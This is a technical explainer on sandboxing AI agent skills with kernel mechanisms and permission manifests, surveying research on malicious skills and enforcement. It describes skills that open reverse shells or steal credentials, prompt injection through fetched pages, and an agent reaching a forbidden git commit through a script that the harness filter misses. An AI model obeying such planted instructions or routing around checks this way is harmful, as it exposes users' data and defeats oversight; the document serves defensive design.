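# Kernel-level sandboxing and manifest enforcement for AI agent skills

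## Skills, tools and the operating system beneath them

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms or preparing a software release. An agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files as well as produce text. When it follows a skill, it has the same access as the person who started it. On a developer's laptop, that usually includes every document in the home directory and the keys to several online services. Kernel-level sandboxing is one way to narrow this access. A machine-readable document called a manifest lists the files, programs, network destinations and secrets that a skill may use, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks requests for anything else.

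### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill requires only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a short header with a name and description, followed by ordinary prose addressed to the model. The standard's site, Agent Skills, also lists optional subfolders for scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex have since adopted it.

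Agents load skills in stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. At startup, only the name and description of each installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing text that comes before any user request. When a request seems to match a description, the model loads the whole of SKILL.md into its context window, which holds everything it is currently working from. It then loads supporting files if the instructions point to them. The agent runs bundled scripts through a shell, and as Li and colleagues describe the design, only a script's output enters the context window, never its source code. A script can therefore print "conversion complete" after also doing things that its output doesn't mention.

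A skill's text also only loosely determines the agent's behaviour. The model decides whether a skill's description fits the task, and no compiler or type checker verifies that decision. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, call it a common misconception that a skill specifies a precise workflow. A skill describes how to reach a goal, and the model picks the commands at run time, so the same skill can lead to different commands depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context. Even a close reading of SKILL.md will therefore give an incomplete list of the skill's permissions.

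### Whose access a skill uses

Installing a skill means copying a folder to where the agent looks for it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that this gives the skill authority to direct the agent, but no privileges that the agent's session lacked. The problem is that the session already had many privileges.

Security researchers use the term ambient authority for access that a program has because of the account it runs under, not because anyone granted it for the task. An image-converting skill only needs to read one picture and write another, but it runs in a session that can also read the user's SSH keys (which are used to log in to other machines), the access tokens in environment variables and every other project on the disk. Ambient authority makes possible an old problem called the confused deputy, in which someone induces a program to use its legitimate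 access on their behalf. Here the agent is the deputy, acting with its user's access while following some instructions from a stranger who wrote the skill.

The user's consent does little to limit this. Li and colleagues note that a single approval at installation covers all later sessions and every kind of action, even after someone changes the skill's files. The format has an optional field for naming tools, but the field doesn't restrict what a skill can reach.

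What a skill can access, and so how exposed the user is, depends on the product and how it is set up. The same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted Claude API, but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, the company's coding agent, unless the user turns on the file and network isolation that Claude Code now offers.

### From a tool call to a system call

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the loop, offers the model tools, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. A tool call is one such request in structured form, for example to run a shell command.

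Suppose a user asks an agent to put last month's sales figures into a PDF and email it to head office, and an installed skill has a script, build.py, for this.

1. The harness sends the model the request, along with the descriptions of the available tools and skills. The model answers with a tool call to read the skill's SKILL.md. The harness runs it and appends the text to the conversation.
2. Having read the instructions, the model returns a second tool call: run the shell command "python3 build.py".
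3. The harness parses the call and compares it with its rules. It may allow the command, refuse it or ask the user. A tool-call check acts at this point, and it has the name of the tool and the text of the command to go on.
4. The harness starts a shell, and the shell starts Python as a child process. The child inherits the user's identity and, by default, the environment variables with any secrets in them.
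5. Python opens the sales file, starts a separate program to make the PDF and connects to the mail server. None of these appears in any tool call.
6. The script prints a line of text and exits. The harness appends the line to the conversation, and the model reads it and decides what to do next.

The kernel comes in at steps 4 and 5. It controls the disk, the network and the memory, and ordinary programs cannot access them directly. To open a file, connect to an address or run another program, they must send the kernel a request, known as a system call. Starting Python alone takes hundreds of these calls. The harness makes one decision about a short string, while the kernel handles every operation that follows from it and has the actual file, program or address for each.

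The kernel handles requests from a process, the programs it starts, and the programs those start in turn. Together they form a process tree, and a restriction on the first process can extend to the whole tree. This makes kernel enforcement attractive for agents, whose commands often start other commands.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system for enforcing agent policies in the kernel, gives the example of a "git commit" inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. Suppose a project forbids commits before the tests have passed, and the harness refuses any shell command containing "git commit" until then. The agent writes that command into release.sh and later asks to run "bash release.sh". The harness allows this because the string doesn't match its rule. When bash reaches the commit line, it makes a system call to run git with the argument "commit". The kernel can refuse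 that call before git starts.

An indirect path is a route like this one, which leads to an effect that no tool call shows. A better harness could narrow the gap here by scanning files as the agent writes them, because the text of release.sh passed through a tool call. But scanning could miss a script that arrived with the skill, downloaded its second half, or assembled the word "commit" from pieces, and a compiled program has no readable text to scan. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, ActPlane resolved at least twice as many violations as filters on prompts or tool calls.

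Enforcing rules in the kernel also has a weakness. System calls carry file names and addresses but very little information about purpose, so a rule's effectiveness depends largely on which operation it names. A rule against running git does not stop a program that uses its own built-in implementation of Git instead of starting the usual one. Zheng and colleagues concede this case but note that the substitute's file writes and network connections still reach the kernel. A rule about writing to the folder where Git keeps its history would therefore catch it.

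One of the main ways to add such rules on Linux is eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The kernel checks that each program is safe before it can run. An eBPF program attached at a suitable point can refuse an operation before it takes effect, and an administrator can load or replace the program without rebuilding the kernel.

Pirch and colleagues compare the harness to an operating system kernel, with the model as an untrusted user, tools as system calls and skills as programs. The analogy is useful for applying old ideas such as least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. But a real kernel runs at a higher privilege level than the programs it controls, whereas in all four agents the researchers examined, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed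 incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text-processing code may well be able to get around the file controls.

### Three ways for a skill to do harm

Malicious skills are designed to attack the people who install them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill presented as a calculator, with a script that opens a reverse shell, a connection that gives a remote attacker a command line on the user's machine. Li and colleagues recount a demonstration in which a supposed GIF converter downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent. The attack can also be a written instruction in SKILL.md that tells the agent to collect credentials and send them somewhere.

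Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) distinguishes a direct form, in which the user tries to override the model's guardrails, from an indirect form, in which a third party hides the text in a web page or document. The indirect form can make a benign skill harm its user if the skill fetches a page containing such text. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which about one in eight referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Many defences try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, but this works badly for skills because a skill file consists entirely of instructions, so a planted command looks just like the legitimate ones around it.

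Skills can do damage even when nobody is hostile. A cleanup script that empties the folder named in a variable will start at the top of the disk if the variable is blank. The model can also misread a sound instruction or plan badly. Pandey and colleagues inspected 6,309 marketplace listings from the middle of the popularity range. Half contained evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% that they could write files, 31% that they could send data over the network and 13% that they could reach credentials. An automated scan judged only about one in twenty to have malicious or suspicious intent. These percentages describe the sample, not whole marketplaces, and a capability in a skill's files doesn't prove that the skill uses it. Still, most of the access that skills have belongs to skills written without harmful intent.

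A kernel limit applies to all three in the same way because it restricts the operation regardless of motive. If a skill may write only inside one project folder, the kernel stops both the command with the blank variable and the ransomware from changing files outside it.

### How many skills there are, and how many are malicious

Skills have no central registry, so every count depends on where the researchers looked. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026. Half were exact copies of another file, which left 1,877,981 distinct texts. The true total is larger, because GitHub's search skips private repositories, most forks and anything outside a repository's default branch. Marketplaces mostly index these same files. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) records 1,640,440 skills on the largest index,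 SkillsMP, on 6 June 2026. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, counted over 64,000 on ClawHub, another marketplace. The number of skills seems to be growing quickly, since a crawl of one marketplace in December 2025 found 15,082.

Confirmed malicious skills are far fewer. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and identified 4,287 with suspicious patterns. They ran these in isolated containers baited with fake credentials, then manually reviewed the 762 that triggered an alarm. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630 of the skills collected. This is a minimum, since they never ran the other 94,093. A single actor was behind more than half of the malicious skills, and the registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

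A later scan by Etteib and colleagues covered about 134,000 skills on three marketplaces. Human reviewers confirmed 131 as malicious, close to one in a thousand, and 82 of those posed as something harmless. The rate looks higher on ClawHub, where *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills. Guo and colleagues give the number scanned as 3,984, which puts the rate at nearly 2%, though the 76 include copies republished under new names. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites, and 81% came from two accounts. These rates can't be very stable when so few uploaders account for so many of the malicious skills. According to Li and colleagues, a single campaign in February 2026 involved at least 1,184 skills, more than any of the studies above confirmed.

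*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pools 7,505 malicious skills from eleven sources. Some were found in circulation, but researchers built or altered others for testing, so the total is the size of a test set and not a count of live threats.

A small number of malicious skills can reach many machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned existing skills, added credential-stealing code later and reached 1.7 million downloads. Attackers sometimes inflate download counts with automated accounts, so the number of victims may be much lower. The timing matters more to a defender, because a user who read the files before installing could have found nothing wrong.

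Scanning offers limited protection. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that fake copies of popular Claude Code skills have been installing a password stealer on Windows since July 2026, and that one copy was still listed on the marketplace skills.sh after passing three security scans. On skills from sources absent from its training data, Wang and colleagues' strongest trained detector caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. The off-the-shelf scanners that raised few false alarms missed most of the attacks.

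It is possible to limit what a skill can do without first guessing its intentions. Someone has to record what the skill may do in terms a machine can check, such as which folders and programs it may use and which server it may connect to. The kernel then has to refuse everything else, both to the script and to everything the script starts. Anyone relying on this also has to know which decisions it leaves open. For example, if a sales skill may read the sales figures and connect to the company's mail server, the kernel will let it mail the figures to the wrong person.

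## Writing a manifest that states what a skill may do

The skill format already includes a field that resembles a list of permissions. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines `allowed-tools` as an optional, experimental list of tools that an agent may run without asking first. Leaving a tool off the list doesn't forbid it. The example value, `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, pre-approves every shell command that starts with git or jq, along with the tool for reading files.

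The effect of the `allowed-tools` field depends on the agent. In Claude Code, according to Pandey and colleagues, listed tools run without a confirmation prompt and all other tools stay callable. Dreadnode documents that its own agent runtime shows the field to the model as guidance but does not enforce it. Codex ignores the field, according to AgentOps' *Codex Skill API Contract*, a third-party compatibility guide. Writing `allowed-tools: Read` therefore does not limit a skill to reading files in any of the three, and in Claude Code it removes the confirmation prompt for Read.

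Tool names would make poor permissions even if an agent enforced them. "Read" doesn't specify a folder, and git can start other programs through its own settings. An author can also mention network access in the compatibility field, but that field holds free text, such as "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet", which a program can't use to check a connection to a particular server. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified", and the wording on tools that he quoted is still in it. Pandey and colleagues count four proposals in the standard's repository for new fields covering environment access, credentials, capabilities and required permissions.

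OpenAI has tried putting permissions in a separate file. A change to the Codex code, *feat(skills): add permission profiles from openai.yaml metadata*, let a skill's openai.yaml file request network access and list folders for reading and writing. The loader compiled these into a sandbox policy, but the change left enforcement to later work. If the loader couldn't parse the file, it loaded the skill without the policy, so a typo could remove a restriction. An empty permissions block at first produced a read-only sandbox, but a later change by Chen, in *Agent IDE*, gave it the same effect as no block. An author who leaves the block empty to mean "this skill needs nothing" now gets no restriction beyond the session's own. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* describes the file as covering only "appearance and dependencies", and users write the permission profiles in OpenAI's *Permissions* themselves.

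Li and colleagues explain that a harness can put a skill in a sandbox, but nobody can tell whether the sandbox is adequate, because skills don't have to make a binding declaration of what they need. They contrast skills with ChatGPT Plugins, an extension system that OpenAI closed in April 2024, in which a plugin could perform only the operations in its manifest.

### What authors declare when nothing checks them

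Pandey and colleagues measured how skill authors use allowed-tools. In July and August 2026, they scanned 6,309 listings from the marketplaces SkillsMP (3,947) and ClawHub (2,362). A language model read every file in each skill and recorded the capabilities it found evidence for. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox. The model found evidence of file reading in 35% of the listings, slightly more often than file writing or network access.

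Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, 770 declared any tools. The researchers compared these declarations with the skills' inferred capabilities in the five classes that both could express. They left out credentials and environment variables, which the field has no terms for. Only 166 declarations matched. 457 (59%) understated what the skill could do and 304 overstated it, including 157 that did both in different classes. Skill authors mostly left out shell and network access and listed file reading that the skill didn't need.

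Authors on ClawHub declared tools nearly twice as often as those on SkillsMP (17.7% against 9.9%). But 88% of the ClawHub declarations understated what the skill does, compared with 31% on SkillsMP. The study doesn't establish why. One publisher had 266 of the sampled listings, so the habits of a few prolific authors could account for some of the gap.

The measurements also depend on how the model labels each skill. Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, makes the scanner, and nobody outside the company has validated its labels. The sandbox runs are consistent with the measurements, though on a small scale. In those runs, 91 of the declaring skills used at least one comparable capability, and 54 of those used one they hadn't declared.

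Earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and voice assistants found the opposite error, with developers asking for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. Android blocks a protected operation if the app hasn't requested the permission, so developers soon notice when they've left one out, but an unnecessary permission doesn't stop the app from working. A skill still works if its manifest leaves permissions out, and writing the list takes effort. If kernels start to enforce skill manifests, authors will probably begin to request too many permissions, and reviewers will need to look for ones that a skill doesn't use.

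### The parts of an enforceable rule

A hypothetical skill called invoice-upload reads invoices in one folder, runs one bundled Python script and sends the results to one accounting service. A machine-enforceable rule for it needs a subject, a resource, a right and often a constraint. For example, the processes started for this skill (subject) may read (right) the invoice folder (resource), but only files directly inside it (constraint). The rule would apply to everything the user runs if it had no subject, and it would let the skill read SSH keys as well as invoices if it didn't name a specific resource.

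*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a small vocabulary in this style, including `net.egress(host)` for reaching a server, `fs.read(path)` for reading under a path and `spawn.proc(cmd)` for starting a program. It also separates writes the harness can undo from writes it can't, which helps in deciding when to ask the user. Whether a write can be undone depends on whether the harness buffers the change first. The kernel receives the same write request either way, so it can't enforce the distinction by itself.

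The manifest also needs a default for operations that no rule mentions. Kernel enforcement should refuse them, and an empty manifest should mean no access. The Codex change shows how easily an empty block can come to mean something else.

Version and signature fields tie the rules to a particular copy of the skill. In Metere's scheme, the signature covers both the manifest and the skill's files, so changing the script invalidates it. The version number only goes up, and the harness rejects an older signed manifest once it has seen a newer one. Otherwise an attacker could bring back an old release with a known flaw. These checks would catch someone who altered a signed skill without the signing key. But an author who turns malicious can sign the new version properly, so a valid signature identifies who approved the files but doesn't show that they are safe.

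A manifest from a stranger should also count only as a request. grith's *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell* recommends that the host intersect the request with the operator's own policy:

granted permissions = requested permissions ∩ permissions the operator allows

If a malicious author requests the whole disk, the skill gets only what the operator's policy already allows. The intersection of the manifest and the policy must also cover constraints, such as limits on folders. If the skill asks for all of the user's documents and the policy allows only the invoice folder, the skill gets only the invoice folder.

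### SkillGuard's permission entries

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller format, in which the manifest is a JSON file with a list of permission entries. Each entry has a capability and an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it or ask the user to confirm it. An entry can also have a priority, a message for the user, and constraints that limit file access to the workspace or certain path prefixes, or rule out commands that match a pattern. An earlier system, AgentBound, used similar Android-style manifests for tool servers.

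During a session, SkillGuard combines entries from the workspace's default policy, the manifests of the loaded skills and the user's approvals. It records where each entry came from, and entries can expire. If the user chooses "allow this session" at a prompt, SkillGuard copies the original entry's constraints into the new grant, so approving writes to one folder doesn't allow writes to the rest of the disk.

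When entries conflict, priority determines which one applies, but the paper gives no rule for entries with equal priority. Applying the denial would be safer. The paper is also inconsistent about capabilities that no entry covers. In one passage SkillGuard prompts the user, and in another it blocks the action. An eBPF check must return a decision immediately and can't wait for the user, so a manifest enforced in the kernel should deny any capability it doesn't list.

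SkillGuard's taxonomy defines 21 kinds of protected object in eight groups, with separate permissions for different actions on them. It assigns each permission a protection level: normal, dangerous, system or redact. The permissions describe what an agent does, and some correspond poorly to what a kernel can observe.

| Group | Example from the taxonomy | What a kernel check can observe |
|---|---|---|
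| Storage | Writing a file | The file and the type of access |
| Code repository | Pushing a commit | A program starting and a network connection |
| Network | Posting to a website | The address and port, but usually not the encrypted request |
| Execution | Creating a process | The program file and its arguments |
| Hardware | Using the camera | Access to the device |
| System | Reading an environment variable | Nothing, because the value is already in the program's memory |
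| Secrets | Reading an SSH key | The file, if the secret is in a file |
| Agent ecosystem | Loading text into the model's context | At most an ordinary file read or network connection |

SkillGuard works at the level of tool calls. For shell commands, a small language-model agent reads the command and any workspace scripts it refers to, and infers the permissions they need. A kernel check wouldn't need this inference for files and connections, because it acts on the operation itself.

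To test the taxonomy, Pan and colleagues took 20 skills from each of the 63 categories on SkillsMP, half chosen for having the most stars and half at random. Two annotators read the 1,260 skills without consulting the taxonomy and marked each instruction to act on a specific resource. They found such instructions in 784 skills, with 1,408 mentions of protected objects. All but one mention fitted the predefined list, a coverage of 99.93%.

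That is good evidence that the list has few gaps for actions stated in a skill's instructions. The evidence doesn't cover what scripts do beyond those instructions. Broad categories also make high coverage easy, since almost any instruction about a file fits under "file", but they can let attacks through. In Pan and colleagues' tests, one successful attack forwarded a user's email to an outsider with the same permissions that the skill needed to send ordinary email. They conclude that network permissions should name domains or web addresses.

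### Three sources for a manifest

A skill's author knows what it is for and is the obvious person to write its manifest, but the marketplace data show that authors are unreliable at this when nothing depends on the manifest. People who take more care can agree closely. Two members of Pan's team independently wrote manifests for the skills in their security tests, averaging 7.4 permissions per skill, and their agreement score was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Manifests that agree can still be incomplete. On one of the three agents tested, legitimate tasks failed more often under these manifests, and Pan and colleagues suggest that missing permissions may be the reason.

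Static analysis infers permissions by reading the skill without running it. It tends to include too many permissions because it counts code that may never run. It can also miss code that the skill loads later, if a dependency has no fixed version and changes after the analysis. Pandey and colleagues found at least one dependency without a fixed version in 2,830 of the 2,871 listings that declared dependencies.

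Observed runs have the opposite weakness, because a run exercises only some of the code. About one in twelve of Pandey and colleagues' listings used a shell in the sandbox, although half showed evidence that they could. The researchers also found a family of skills whose setup script changes the agent's configuration. No other file mentions the script, so the sandbox agent never ran it. Recordings also include actions that the skill didn't cause. A smaller set of runs had a control without the skill, and in the control the agent still used a shell and read environment variables every time. A manifest built from such a recording would grant both permissions to every skill.

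If the static analysis misses nothing and the recording excludes the harness's own activity, the results should nest:

observed operations ⊆ possible operations ⊆ inferred operations

A sensible procedure is to draft the manifest from observed runs and have a person review any operations that appear only in the static analysis. Some will come from dead code, and others from code for rare but legitimate cases, such as a damaged invoice. The observed operations also need review, because if the skill steals passwords during the recorded run, both methods will list access to the password file as a requirement. Only someone who knows what the skill is for can tell that this access should be removed.

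### Checking a declaration against the skill's files

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, gives a precise test of whether a declaration is wide enough. The tool, SkillFortify, recognises eight resources: the file system, network, environment, shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and databases. Each has one of four access levels, in the order none < read < write < admin. SkillFortify infers a level for every resource from the skill's text and code, and the skill passes if

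inferred(r) ≤ declared(r) for every resource r.

For invoice-upload, SkillFortify would infer file-system read from the file operations and environment read from the access token. The command that starts the script implies shell write, and a web request that sends data implies network write. If the author had declared only read access for the network, the skill would fail, because write is a higher access level than read.

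Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes the analysis can't exceed its declaration in any run, but only for the behaviours that the analysis models. The analysis recognises these by patterns such as web addresses and file-operation keywords, and each rule assigns a high enough level once its pattern matches. A script that assembles a web address at run time may not contain a matching pattern, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that the tool misses some attacks for this reason.

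On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.15%. These figures imply it missed about 20 of the malicious skills. It would probably do worse on new attacks, because its catalogue of dangerous patterns and the benchmark's malicious skills draw on the same earlier collections.

The eight resources are also much too broad to protect the user by themselves. With "file-system read" and "network write", invoice-upload could read an SSH key and send it anywhere. Declaring the shell is even riskier, because a shell command can reach most of the other resources. The same containment test could work with specific folders and hosts, but the analysis would then have to work out which ones a script can reach. SkillFortify doesn't enforce anything at run time. Bhardwaj specifies what a future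 sandbox would have to guarantee, and kernel checks could provide part of that guarantee.

### Four levels of verification

Metere adds a manifest field that records how thoroughly someone has checked the skill. This level determines when the harness stops to ask a person about an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions that need a person |
|---|---|---|
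| Unverified | None | All of them |
| Declared | A trusted signer has read the skill and vouches for its list of capabilities | Those outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed adversarial tests | Those outside the list |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof shows that the skill stays within its list | Those outside the list |

The reasoning is that people who have to approve everything soon approve without reading. If a skill is checked once, before the session, the harness needs to ask only about what the check didn't cover. In Metere's paper, as in SkillGuard's, one passage refuses an undeclared capability and another lets a person approve it. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) applies the levels to a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In its strict mode, an extension that declares network access needs a signed manifest, a list of permitted hosts and at least the tested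 level.

The formal level was only an aspiration until Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposed three checks for it:

1. A static analysis works out every effect that each script could have and compares these with the manifest. When it meets code that it can't analyse, such as a call that runs text as a program, it assumes that any effect is possible and the script fails.
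2. The harness passes all tool calls through one function, and a type checker verifies that this function accepts only calls whose capability is in the manifest.
3. A solver searches for a sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, that changes something without a matching approved entry in the audit log.

If all three succeed, then by the theorem every capability in a session is declared in the manifest. But Metere's definition counts even refused requests, and no harness can stop a model from requesting an undeclared capability, so the defensible claim is only that no undeclared capability takes effect.

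The proof assumes that the static analysis misses nothing, that no tool call bypasses the checking function and that nobody has compromised the harness or the signing key. Metere's implementation doesn't clearly meet the first assumption, because it scans scripts for patterns and can miss effects that a full analysis would find. It also does the third check by trying every sequence of calls. Ten capabilities and eight calls give about 214 million sequences, which a computer can work through, but Metere puts the typical limit at around 100 calls, which gives far too many sequences to try. Even a perfect proof wouldn't stop the model from revealing a secret in its ordinary reply to the user, because replying uses no declared capability.

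The skill is packaged with its evidence in what Metere calls a proof-carrying bundle, which contains the results of the three checks and a signed statement linking those results to the manifest. The harness repeats the checks when it loads the skill, so it doesn't have to rely on whoever produced the original results. If it can't reproduce them, the skill loses its formal status.

Kernel enforcement limits the damage from mistakes in this analysis. Suppose the scan misses a line in upload.py that opens the user's SSH key. The script can read the key if the harness relies on the proof alone, but it gets an error if the kernel enforces the manifest's file list.

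### A manifest for the invoice skill

The manifest below uses an invented syntax. The comment on each line names the component that can enforce that line. The loader is the part of the harness that checks a skill before use. A proxy is a separate program that relays the skill's web traffic and can inspect it.

```yaml
schema: 1                              # loader
skill: invoice-upload                  # loader
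version: 4                             # loader
content_hash: <hash of all files>      # loader
verification: declared                 # loader
signer: finance-tools                  # loader
signature: <covers all other lines>    # loader

subject: process-tree                  # kernel, once the harness marks the first process
default: deny                          # kernel

files:
  - path: ${invoices}                  # kernel, once the loader fills in the folder
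    rights: [list, read]               # kernel
  - path: ${skill}                     # kernel, once the loader fills in the folder
    rights: [list, read]               # kernel
  - include: python3-runtime           # kernel, once the loader expands it
    rights: [list, read]               # kernel

programs:
  - run: /usr/bin/python3              # kernel
    script: scripts/upload.py          # harness
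    start_other_programs: false        # kernel

network:
  - host: api.ledger.example           # kernel, once a helper finds its addresses
    port: 443                          # kernel
    method: POST                       # proxy

secrets:
  - variable: LEDGER_TOKEN             # harness

purpose: upload this month's invoices  # no component
```

The author can't know where each user keeps invoices, so the file has a placeholder and the user picks the folder at installation. The python3-runtime entry stands for the libraries and certificates that any Python program of this kind needs. Without it, the script would fail before reading any invoices. No entry grants write access, so the kernel would block Python's usual attempt to save a compiled copy of its code. Python still runs without that copy, but a manifest drafted from an observed run might have listed that write as a requirement.

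The kernel can ensure that Python is the only program the skill runs, but not that Python runs only upload.py, because Python also accepts code on its command line. The harness can close this gap by building the command itself instead of taking it from the model. The kernel works with numerical network addresses, so a helper has to look up the address for the host's name, and any other site at that address would be reachable too. The request method is inside the encrypted traffic, so restricting it requires a proxy. The harness controls the token by passing the script that environment variable and none of the user's others. Once the script has the token, the kernel can't stop it from reading the token in its own memory.

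Turning these lines into kernel checks is a separate job, but those checks will not enforce the purpose. If the folder holds three years of invoices, the kernel will let the script upload all of them. The user can prevent this by pointing the placeholder at a folder that contains only this month's invoices.

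## Choosing a kernel mechanism and a strength of isolation

To enforce the invoice-upload manifest, the kernel mainly has to let the script read the invoice folder and its own files, block all writing, keep it from starting any program except Python, and limit its connections to the accounting service. Linux has several mechanisms for this, but most cover only part of the list. Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* lists seven, and the browser picks among them according to what the running kernel supports. An agent harness has to make a similar choice and also decide whether a skill should share the user's kernel at all, because a skill that exploits a kernel flaw can get past every rule the kernel enforces.

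### Six ways to restrict a process

Seccomp attaches a filter to a process, and the kernel runs the filter on every system call the process makes. The filter receives the call's number and arguments as integers and returns a verdict, such as allow, refuse or kill the process. It can block the creation of internet sockets, because the type of socket is one of those integers, but it can't distinguish the invoice folder from the folder with the SSH keys. When Python opens a file, the argument is a pointer (the memory address where the file's name begins), and a seccomp filter can't follow pointers. Following them would be unsafe anyway, because another thread could change the name after the check but before the kernel used it. The destination of a network connection is also behind a pointer, so the filter can't check that either.

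A process can install a filter on itself without administrator rights if it first sets a flag called no_new_privs. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a guide to the Codex sandbox code, explains that the flag stops the process from gaining privileges through special program files and that the process can't clear it again. Every program the process starts inherits the filter. The process can add stricter filters later but can't remove one. Filters have worked since Linux 3.5 in 2012, so old kernels are rarely a problem. A newer kernel can be a problem if the filter works by listing forbidden system calls, because it won't cover calls added after it was written.

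With Landlock, a process tells the kernel which rights it wants to keep in which folders. The kernel then refuses the process and its descendants any other access of those kinds. This doesn't require an administrator, and the process can only make its rules stricter. Landlock could let invoice-upload read the invoice folder, start only Python and connect only to port 443. It couldn't limit those connections to one server, because its network rules specify ports, not addresses. A folder rule also covers everything beneath the folder, so Landlock can't directly make one subfolder read-only inside a folder that the skill can change.

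Landlock arrived in Linux 5.13 and has gained features since, including port rules in 6.7. A program can request Landlock on a best-effort basis, as the Codex code does according to OpenOxide, and an older kernel then applies whichever rules it supports. This keeps the agent working, but on Linux 6.1 a best-effort request for file and port rules would apply only the file rules, without an error.

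A namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system. A process in a new mount namespace has its own arrangement of folders, and one in a new network namespace has no outside connection until someone sets one up. Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that sets up these namespaces and starts a command inside them. It could give the invoice script a read-only file system containing only the invoice folder, the skill's folder and the Python runtime, so the script would have no path to the SSH keys.

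An ordinary user can run bubblewrap if the system allows unprivileged user namespaces, in which a process has administrator powers only over its own view of the system. Whether the system allows them depends more on the distribution than on the kernel version. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex users on Ubuntu 24.04 may need administrator rights to load an extra AppArmor profile before bubblewrap works, while on Ubuntu 25.04 the packaged version should work without one. If the profile doesn't help, the documentation suggests switching off Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces, which removes it for every program on the machine.

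Bubblewrap's arrangement of folders normally stays fixed once the command has started, which makes it hard to enforce rules about files that don't exist yet. A Codex permission profile can deny access to files matching a pattern, such as every file ending in .env, but OpenAI explains that on Linux, Codex may have to turn the pattern into a list of matching files before the sandbox starts. The rule may therefore miss matching files that appear later or are in folders deeper than the scan reached.

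AppArmor enforces profiles that an administrator loads into the kernel. A profile usually applies to one program, identified by its path, and lists the files the program may use, the programs it may start and the kinds of network connection it may open. The administrator can replace a profile without a reboot, and the new rules also apply to processes already running under the old one. But a profile for Python would restrict all the user's Python programs, so the harness would have to start the skill under a separate profile. AppArmor does not restrict a program that has no profile. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five sandbox products on an Ubuntu server with AppArmor enabled and found that none ran under a profile by default.

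Seatbelt is the macOS counterpart. A harness writes a profile and passes it to sandbox-exec along with the command, and the kernel applies the profile to the command and every process it starts. A profile can restrict access to files, programs, the network and system services, and an ordinary user can apply one. Apple marks sandbox-exec as deprecated and publishes no full reference for the profile language, so developers who rely on it have to test their profiles on each macOS release.

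eBPF programs on LSM hooks can make the most detailed decisions of the six. A program on the hook for opening files works with the kernel's own record of the file, after the kernel has resolved the name, so swapping the name no longer helps an attacker. Another program can compare a connection's address with the addresses that the manifest allows. An administrator or a privileged service has to load these programs, but can then change a skill's permissions at any time by updating a BPF map.

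| Mechanism | What its rules can cover | Administrator needed | Changes while the process runs | Older kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp | System calls and their integer arguments | No | Stricter only | Filters need Linux 3.5 |
| Landlock | Folders, files and TCP ports | No | Stricter only | Needs 5.13; best-effort mode drops newer rules |
| Namespaces with bubblewrap | Which folders exist, which are writable, whether there is a network | Sometimes, for setup | Normally none | Depends mostly on the distribution's settings |
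| AppArmor | File paths, programs, kinds of connection | Yes | Yes, by reloading the profile | May not enforce newer kinds of rule |
| Seatbelt | Files, programs, network access, system services | No | None | macOS only |
| eBPF on LSM hooks | Files, programs, addresses and stored state | Yes | Yes, by updating a map | Needs 5.7, and some systems leave it off at boot |

### Why one mechanism is seldom enough

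A sandbox built only on seccomp would have to let the invoice script open files in general, including the SSH keys. Bubblewrap can hide the keys, but the script can still make any system call, including calls that run faulty kernel code.

Copy Fail, a Linux flaw made public in April 2026, shows why that matters. It let an ordinary user become the machine's administrator. Arges, Zaman and Islam, in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability*, trace it to a cryptography feature that programs reach through a special type of socket. Hiding folders doesn't affect sockets, but a seccomp filter could have blocked that type because it is an integer argument.

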